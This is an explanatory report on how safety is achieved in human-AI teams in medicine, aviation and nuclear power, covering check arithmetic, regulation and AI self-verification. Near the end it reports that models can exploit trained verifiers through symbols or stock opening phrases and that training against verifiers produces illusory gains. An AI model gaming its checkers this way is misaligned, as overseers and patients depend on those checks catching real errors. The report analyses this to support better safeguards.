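# Human-AI teams in safety-critical work: self-checking, redundancy and verified hand-offs

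## The question and the parts of a human-AI team

Work is safety-critical if a failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. Examples include prescribing drugs, flying an airliner, running a reactor and operating a driverless car. Hospitals, airlines, power plants and driverless-car operators are giving AI systems some of these tasks, usually with people still involved. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that share a task, whoever makes the final decision.

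Many researchers define "human-AI team" more narrowly. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) requires the members to work "interdependently toward shared objectives", and other definitions add trust, shared plans and roles that shift during the work. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and concluded that such definitions are too abstract to separate a teammate from a tool. The distinction matters little for safety, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether the AI counts as a teammate or a tool.

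The important question is where a human-AI team gets its safety. One source is structure, meaning the checks, spare components, hand-off procedures and backups around a model. The other is raw capability, which is how often the model gets the task right working alone. Operators can invest in both, but they often have to choose which to rely on, for instance when deciding whether a doctor must keep reading everything a model produces.

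### One case, step by step

A prescription renewal in Utah has most of the parts of a human-AI team. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew some medicines through Doctronic, an AI service. The state has set aside certain rules for the service under an agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) limited to 12 months. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The system then outputs a decision on whether to renew.

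A self-check is a test that an AI system applies to its own output before releasing it. In Utah, the system's own rules serve as this check and determine when it must stop and call a clinician. That call is a deferral, in which the AI system passes the whole case to a person instead of deciding it. A hand-off is the transfer of a task already in progress, with responsibility for it, from one team member to another, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver mid-journey. In a verified hand-off, the receiver confirms what was transferred and the sender checks the confirmation.

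The next part is the independent check, a test of the output by a person, program or model that did not produce it. Doctronic's physicians do this check, but less often as the pilot goes on. They review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything leaves the system and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, the system works alone unless its rules require help. (A law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, instead describes the later stage as a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions.) A physician who reviews a renewal afterwards cannot stop a wrong one from going out, but can shorten the time the patient spends on it and learn how often the system errs.

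If the system approves the renewal, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. The state requires it to be labeled as coming from an automated system, which gives the pharmacist a reason to check it carefully (Drug Topics, 2026). A physician and a pharmacist who could each catch the same mistake provide redundancy, meaning that more than one component can do the same job, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Redundancy is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which several redundant components fail together for a shared reason. For example, a physician and a pharmacist who rely on the same out-of-date medication list will miss the same drug interaction.

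The last part is the backup, which should work even when everything before it has gone wrong. Doctronic's backup is a set of fixed limits. According to News From The States, the system cannot issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change a treatment plan. It can still wrongly continue a medicine. Machinery allows more active backups. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the examples of an interlock on a cooling valve and a boundary that a vehicle may not cross. Such devices seldom replace the AI because, as Adelard points out, if a conventional program could do the AI's job, the operator would have used it in the first place. The usual recovery is therefore to bring the system to a safe state or give control to a person.

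The early data from Utah are limited. Nonalgorithmic cites state figures, obtained by journalists, that show 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a mistake shared by the physician and the system counts as agreement, and when they disagree, either may be wrong.

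The wider dispute has also arisen on a small scale in the pilot. The state presents renewals as routine, guideline-based work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years, and it asked for an immediate suspension. On this view, the old, slow renewal process was a check on the treatment, and the pilot removes it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This reply depends on how the team is structured, and it stops applying to each group of medicines once physicians no longer review those refills beforehand.

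### Kinds of team

Researchers have most often studied teams in which the AI advises and a person decides. Hughes and Habli put 18 of the studies in their sample, about a third, in this group. The sample is a poor guide to hospitals or cockpits, however, because most of the experiments ran in simulations or commercial video games, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one kind of team to another.

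In other teams the AI decides under supervision. Utah's first phase worked this way, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for medical chatbots, in which licensed clinicians read the transcripts and physicians control the prescriptions. A person can also do the work while the AI checks it, for example by looking for hazards that a laboratory researcher has overlooked. Some systems act alone on part of the caseload. Agents from the company Hippocratic AI handle low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and pass the rest to nurses.

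A deployment can move from one arrangement to another without any change to the model, as Utah's does when physician review ends. Adelard grades systems by how much they may do unaided, from supplying information through advice and limited control to full autonomy, and finds each step harder to justify than the one before. Engineers can list the few ways a system that adjusts one valve can fail, but probably nobody can do the same for a system that plans long sequences of actions.

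### Structure or a better model

The argument for structure starts from the premise that every component eventually fails. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and firmly favours safe use. Engineers can vouch for traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but they do not know this about a large neural network, and training it to behave better will be imperfect "because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects". Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue that designers should treat the AI as an untrusted black box, check it from outside and arrange the whole system so that no single failure can cause an accident, which engineers call defence in depth. Adelard reaches much the same view for nuclear sites, arguing that the safety case has to rest mainly on the system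 around the AI component because nobody is likely to gain enough confidence in the component itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other cars and probably needs AI to do so. In their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they accept that such systems need both outside guards and work on the quality of the AI.

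Those who put capability first reply that a better model removes errors at the source, so a tired reviewer doesn't have to find them. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases, and variants of them, drawn from physicians' real requests for specialist advice. Specialists had rated each possible action for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, so the choice of model alone changed the rate more than eightfold.

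Wu and colleagues then ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, who wrote management plans with and without AI help. The help raised their scores, which is augmentation, meaning that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy requires the team to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and the study did not find it, because the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working by themselves.

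The same work also contains evidence for the other side. The physicians often left out valuable recommendations from the AI, and Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including them would have outscored both the physicians and the AI. Having several models work together on an answer also improved the general-purpose models' results, a gain that came from how the models were arranged. All of these scores come from grading written plans against a rubric, so they don't measure what happened to patients. Gonzalez and colleagues note that the evidence on human-AI teams in general is mixed, and some combinations do worse than either member alone.

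Checks also have drawbacks. They take time, and a renewal that takes only a minute matters to a patient with no car or no doctor nearby. They raise false alarms, and Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore a sensor that raises too many, even when an alarm is genuine. People who check machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A more ambitious form of the capability argument is that human oversight will become unnecessary once models are better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) responds that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. It adds that developers train models partly on human approval, which is a poor guide if the people giving it have stopped checking carefully.

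A high test score can also mislead. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Wu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem, in which every model did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice. Operators need to know a model's error rate in the clinic, but they often do not have it when they choose a model.

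### The arithmetic of a check

Of protective layers in AI systems, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For a single check the sum is short. Let e be the model's error rate and c the check's catch rate, the share of real errors that it detects. If somebody corrects every error the check catches, and the check does no damage, then the residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after all checks, is

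residual error rate = e(1 − c)

Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and a check catches 90% of its errors. Out of 10,000 cases, the model gets 200 wrong, the check catches 180, and 20 errors remain, or 0.2%. A model that is wrong in 0.5% of cases and has no check leaves 50 errors, so the weaker model with the check is safer. But if the check catches only half of the errors, 100 remain, or 1%, and the more accurate model is safer.

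The break-even point is a catch rate of 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. By the same calculation, using the range that Wu and colleagues measured, a check would have to catch about 88% of the worst model's severe errors to bring it level with the best model unchecked. That would be hard, particularly because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A missing test is harder to catch than a wrong drug, because the reviewer has to think of it unprompted instead of seeing it on the page. Whether structure or capability matters more therefore depends on the catch rate, which somebody has to measure for each check and each kind of work.

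The same formula applies when the AI does the checking. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. The researcher misses 20%, the AI misses 30% of those, and 6% get past both. Radpour uses the example to criticize a benchmark whose makers judged models unsafe for laboratories because they could not score above 70% on their own. The objection is partly fair, but the 6% figure depends on the AI catching 70% of the hazards the researcher missed, which is not the same as catching 70% of all hazards. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that, with clinicians and language models, a second reader helps only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

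The simple formula also leaves out the harm that checks can do. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that a check wrongly flags. Suppose that a reviewer who receives a false alarm changes the correct output to a wrong one in some share s of cases. Then

residual error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fs

If, for illustration, the 90% check on the 2% model has a false alarm rate of 5%, and the reviewer spoils one in ten of the falsely flagged outputs, the benefit of the check shrinks. It still misses 20 errors in 10,000 cases, but it also flags 490 correct outputs, and the reviewer spoils 49 of them. The total is 69 errors, more than the 50 that the better model leaves with no check.

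An operator who upgrades to the better model has to measure the check's catch rate again, because it may fall. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain, and Adelard notes that a wrong but highly plausible output is hard to tell from a right one. If the check still caught 90% of errors, the better model would leave 5 wrong cases in 10,000. If it caught only 60%, 20 would remain, as many as with the weaker model and a 90% catch rate.

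## What aviation and nuclear regulators require, and how they treat AI

Arithmetic can show which of two arrangements leaves fewer errors, but not how many errors are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators decided what was acceptable for machinery decades ago. Both set their main requirements for functions, such as controlling an airliner's pitch or shutting down a reactor, and leave designers largely free to choose the components. The whole arrangement must meet the requirement even when some of its parts fail.

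### Aviation's one in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft design in the United States, sets out its current rule for airliners in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Europe's rule is much the same. The FAA's rule applies to "failure conditions", which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and grade the result by the harm it would do. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), attaches a probability to each grade.

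| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too busy to rely on | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

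The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It therefore allowed one severe accident from such faults in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. These were rough guesses, but the FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

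The number comes with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, even if they calculate that it fails only once in a trillion hours. The main exemption is for failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, and the FAA does not accept probability calculations as evidence that a failure qualifies.

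Several failures count as one unless the designer can show that they are independent, so two hydraulic pumps that share a power supply count as one pump. To show independence, engineers study equipment that sits close together, outside events such as lightning or a burst tyre, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several parts at once.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. A broken alarm that nobody has tested looks the same as a working alarm that hasn't been triggered. The 2024 rule therefore limits hidden failures. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that the hidden one is already present must not exceed one in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a test about every 100 hours. A physician who approves prescription renewals without reading them creates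 a similar hidden failure, because her approvals look the same as those of a physician who reads them.

The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Designers may instead assume in their analysis that pilots respond correctly to a warning, if the pilots can recognise it and the response does not overload them. The FAA also says that crew action should not replace sound system design.

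### Nuclear power's single failures and five levels

Nuclear regulators apply a similar rule to each safety system. US regulations define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and several failures caused by one occurrence count as a single failure. The protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings become dangerous, must keep working after any single failure.

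A common design has four separate sets of sensors, called channels, and shuts the reactor down if any two register a dangerous reading. A fault in one channel then neither blocks a necessary shutdown nor causes an unnecessary one. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real emergencies, gives a false alarm in 1% of normal checks, and fails independently of the others. The system misses an emergency only if at least three channels miss it, which happens about four times in a million. It shuts down needlessly in about six of every 10,000 normal checks. Voting therefore improves both rates, whereas adjusting a single check usually improves one and worsens the other.

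Operators and governments arrange what the International Atomic Energy Agency describes as five levels of defence in depth around these systems. Sound design and careful operation prevent most faults. Control systems detect the remaining faults and return the plant to normal. Safety systems, such as the protection system and emergency cooling, deal with accidents the designers planned for. If an accident goes beyond those plans, other equipment and procedures limit damage to the core and keep radioactive material inside. Emergency services outside the plant protect the public from any that escapes.

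Each level should work when the one before it has failed, so the levels need to be as independent as practicable. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, they were not independent enough. The tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical switchgear, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

Software makes independence harder to achieve because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Britain's Sizewell B reactor therefore has one protection system that runs on computers and a second that uses older technology without software.

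### What testing can show

A manufacturer might hope to skip all this and prove by testing that a system is reliable enough. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hospital that tests an AI system on 3,000 cases and finds no errors can say only that the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630.

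The same calculation applies to the Utah renewals. If physicians reviewed the first 250 requests for a group of medicines and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After another 1,000 reviews without an error, the upper bound would be 0.24%, and the routine reviews end there.

Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets aviation's safety target. It would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

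Even these bounds are optimistic. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out that such guarantees depend on how the tester sampled the cases and on the configuration tested. The trials have to resemble the cases the system will meet in use and, strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again when the supplier updates the model.

Architecture is meant to close the gap. If each of three channels completes about 3,000 trials without failure, the trials show a failure rate below one in 1,000 for each. If the channels also fail independently, all three fail together less than once in a billion cases. On paper, 9,000 trials then support a claim that would otherwise need about 3 billion. This is the attraction of the "safe use of AI" that Bloomfield and Rushby favour.

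But suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three. The system could then fail as often as once in 20,000 cases, which is 50,000 times the rate in the first calculation. A fourth channel with the same weakness would not help. Testing cannot rule this out either, because showing directly that the three channels fail together less than once in a billion cases would again take 3 billion trials. Engineers have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, by pointing to separate power supplies, separate sensors and different methods. This argument is harder to make for AI models, because models from different companies share many of their errors, according to findings Tan cites.

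### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a new flight-control function called MCAS used only one at a time. When that angle appeared too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, which has a powerful effect on the aircraft. It could act again a few seconds after the pilots countered it.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 false readings from one sensor started the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

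FAA guidance already held that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, but this applies only to failure conditions that engineers have graded as catastrophic. Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight only as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing had tested this assumption in simulators without reproducing the sensor failure that triggered MCAS. On the real flights, that failure also set off several other alerts. Boeing had in effect made the pilots the backup for the missing second sensor without describing MCAS in their manual.

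The redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. A more sophisticated program might have detected the implausible reading by comparing it with other flight data, which would also have been a check against a separate source.

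A hospital that accepts a fallible AI system because a physician will catch its errors is making the same kind of assumption Boeing made, and should test that assumption with realistic errors and distractions. The FAA now advises manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise each warning and can act on it in time. However, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the aviation industry has no well-established document on how to validate such assumptions about people.

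### How EASA treats AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. In the summary that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific regulators, Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person who decides. Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions itself under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention as events unfold.

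Guidance for the lower levels is further along. EASA's November 2025 formal proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, adapting the general framework to each branch of aviation, would follow in 2026. Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent, appears in a draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June. EASA has already been applying some of this guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design.

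EASA says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it lets developers supply less evidence about some AI tools if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. Such a tool may need no formal qualification. If people rely on the output without that check, the developer must qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

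Tan tried a similar division of labour on the design of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the spar's shape. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could enter the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Some stresses calculated later looked acceptable, but there was not enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so the procedure sent those results to an engineer instead of passing them. Tan cautions that even a perfectly reliable check can miss part of the real requirement if nobody wrote that part into the check. This was a single demonstration by the method's own designer, so it shows that the procedure can work but gives little evidence of how often it would catch a bad design.

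### What the second pilot does

EASA has also considered having fewer pilots in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for two to two and a half hours at a time. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres studied for EASA whether this would be as safe as today's two-pilot flying, using literature, interviews, a large survey and simulator experiments (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). In effect, they treated the second pilot as a set of functions and asked what else could perform each one.

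One function of a second pilot is to notice when the other is incapacitated. A simulation study suggested that this takes 90 seconds on average. A colleague can see closing eyes, sweating or a senseless input, and can ask a question if in doubt. Rutten and colleagues judged cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors less accurate than a colleague. Software that looks for illogical inputs would often react late, because a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for long stretches of cruise. For pilots aged 55 to 65, the study puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation on the order of one in a million. If this is read as a rate per flight hour, it is a thousand times the target for a catastrophic failure, so someone or something has to be able to take over.

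The second pilot also cross-checks decisions. Rutten and colleagues expect automation to do this for some predictable tasks but not for every situation, so a lone pilot would still have to check some of his own decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot handling a cabin medical emergency alone initially made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned.

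A sleeping colleague is a weak backup. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and in one experiment most pilots found it hard to follow a procedure that required a newly woken pilot to wait a fixed period before resuming work.

Although other results favoured two alert pilots, crews in one small experiment handled an engine fire as well during a pilot's rest period as outside one. Manufacturers had not shared details of some planned systems, so nobody could estimate how much those systems would help. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", naming incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. EASA restricts the finding to current cockpit designs.

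Under aviation's burden of proof, this is enough to keep the second pilot at the controls, though it is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. It had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

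### Nuclear regulators on AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a similar scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). The scale runs from machines that assist or augment human decisions, through machines that decide under human supervision, to machines that decide with no human intervention. The plan mainly aimed to prepare the agency to review such systems, and it did not set a reliability target for them.

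In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly published more detailed advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They base the amount of scrutiny on the consequences if the AI fails and on how autonomous it is, so a system that searches maintenance records needs much less evidence than one that moves control rods. Because standards specific to AI in nuclear plants were still lacking, they recommend starting from established nuclear engineering principles and adding measures for the ways AI differs from ordinary software.

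In practice this favours structural safeguards such as redundancy, diversity and defence in depth, familiar nuclear principles that a developer can apply without knowing how a model reaches its answers. Adelard's report for the British regulator also favours them. The joint paper is advice, however, and creates no new legal duties.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends some of these ideas beyond aviation and nuclear power to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, although awareness alone may not do much to prevent it.

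The law goes further for some biometric matches. If a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because these authorities are obvious users of the technology.

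Two officers who look at the same blurred photograph separately may still make the same mistake. An aviation regulator would want evidence that their judgments are independent before counting the second officer as an additional safeguard.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness, but sets no numerical target and does not ban single points of failure. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital would learn something about the model's error rate from these instructions, but not how often its own reviewers catch errors.

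These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to start applying them in August 2026, but in June the Council gave final approval to an amendment of the act postponing them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

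For aircraft, the act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules reflect the same requirements. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response.

### Where the comparison with hardware fails

Much of this system was developed around hardware, which wears out in known ways. Engineers can estimate from maintenance records how often bearings wear or seals leak, and so give such failures a probability. The FAA separates these failures from errors, which include design mistakes. For design errors in complex systems, engineers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of checking that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them.

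A learned model fits neither approach well. When it gives a wrong answer, nothing in it has broken, so there is no wear to measure. Development assurance is also difficult. EASA notes that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through requirements. The behaviour depends on the training data, and the errors occur on inputs that nobody listed, so the error rate can change from one hospital to the next. Copies of a model are also little use as backups because, unlike identical pumps, which seldom break down in the same hour, three copies reading the same chart will often make the same mistake.

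*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem, citing unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the reasons. In one case study, of a robot arm for catching space debris, some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

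The functional approach still works when an AI system has a narrow job. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but it can fail in only a few ways: false alerts, misleading information or no predictions. Similarly, an AI system that renews prescriptions can fail by renewing wrongly, refusing wrongly or giving no answer. Engineers can plan for each of these failures without knowing why the model made the mistake. The approach is much less useful for an agent that manages a patient's treatment for months, because its possible failures can't be reduced to a short list.

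Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure does not carry over to medicine either. Even the best model that Wu and colleagues tested is so far from it that the figure can't help a hospital decide whether to use the model. The standard in EASA's crew study would be easier to adopt. A hospital that wants to remove a reviewer could be required to show first that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one. To do so, it would need to know how often the old one goes wrong.

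Borrowing that standard also means counting what people do outside written procedures. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure to follow. Pilots therefore handled a malfunction without written instructions in roughly a quarter of the incidents. An operator that replaces such people with a model may lose a backup that its safety calculations never included.

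## When an AI system checks its own work

An operator that removes a human reviewer often relies on the AI system to check its own work instead. These self-checks differ mainly in how much they depend on the model that made the error. A model that misread a chart may misread it again when checking its answer, while a separate program will not repeat that mistake but may have faults of its own.

### Forms of self-check

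Suppose a model calculates a child's dose from her weight but mistakes pounds for kilograms, making the dose more than twice what it should be. The simplest self-check is to ask the model to reread its answer. It may catch an arithmetic error, but if something in the chart led it to read the weight as kilograms, it will probably make the same mistake again. The system can also ask the model how confident it is and hold back doubtful answers, but the model may be just as confident about a wrong dose as about a right one.

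Sampling uses the randomness in a model's output. The system asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. With nine runs, this filters out a unit error that occurs in two of them, but if the same error occurs in seven, the system selects the wrong dose.

A trained verifier is a model that developers have taught to tell right answers from wrong ones by training it on many examples of both. It may be a separate model or the original one with extra training. Either way, it can learn, for example, that unit errors are common, but a separate model may still miss some of the same errors as the original.

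Tests and tools depend much less on the model. An ordinary program can recalculate the dose and compare it with the published maximum. It will catch the error if it reads the weight and its unit from the medical record, but not if the model passes it the wrong figure. Formal proofs depend on the model least. The model writes every step of an argument in a language that a program can check, and the program accepts or rejects the argument regardless of who wrote it.

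A separate verifier or program has much in common with an independent check, since it did not produce the answer it is checking. This section covers it because it runs inside the AI system, before the system releases any output.

### A worked example

If a model is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it gives 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. A self-check with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged cases, about 30%, are real errors. The system releases the other 865 answers, and 10 of them, about 1.2%, are wrong.

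The error rate among released answers has fallen by more than three quarters, but a person or a system still has to resolve the 135 flagged cases. If a person resolves all of them correctly, 10 errors remain in the original 1,000 cases, an error rate of 1%. If the model tries them again instead, it may correct some of the 40 wrong answers but also change some of the 95 right ones to wrong ones.

### Early studies of self-correction

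In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using the review. On school maths problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of these problems, so the first drop represents eight fewer correct answers, but the other models also did worse after reviewing. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a test of common sense.

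When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a maths problem, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Earlier experiments had reported gains from self-correction because the experimenters used the known answers to stop the model once it was right. When Huang and colleagues used the known answers this way, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. A hospital can't do this because it doesn't know the right answer in advance.

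Other work from that year suggests that the difficulty was finding the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could fix faulty reasoning once told where the mistake was. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answers lowered its performance.

In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the maths problems when it gave one answer to each, and 88.2% when it gave nine and took a vote. When copies of the model debated one another, using the same number of answers, they solved only 83.0%. Much of the benefit that others had attributed to criticism therefore seems to have come from having several answers to compare.

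All of these models are now obsolete. A literature review in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) listed people, tools and other models as the outside sources of feedback that researchers were using instead.

### What trained verifiers catch

Developers can also train a model to check its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and they could also judge another model's solutions. Adding these checks to a vote over 32 answers improved the result. At least part of the weakness seen in 2023 therefore came from a lack of training.

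A verifier's quality depends heavily on which of its two error rates matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a test on maths problems in which a general-purpose language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In a second test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score maths answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

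Applied to the 1,000 cases above, these rates would give the following results.

| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Cases flagged | Errors released | Error rate among released answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 135 | 10 | 1.2% |
| General-purpose model | 66.4% | 16.2% | 187 | 17 | 2.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98.0% | 39.2% | 421 | 1 | 0.2% |

The specialised verifier lets through one error but holds back more than 40% of cases. A hospital with enough staff to review 421 cases might accept that, but a service that sells quick prescription renewals probably would not.

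Verifiers also have weaknesses that an answering model can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the share of wrong answers accepted to an average of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an open model, and 14.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Patients' records are unlikely to contain such tricks, but developers often use verifiers to train models, and this training rewards any answer the verifier accepts. In one experiment, 43% of the apparent gain from such training disappeared when the experimenters rephrased the answers. A verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of errors from a model trained against it than its catch rate on another model's errors would suggest.

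### Self-checks on medical images

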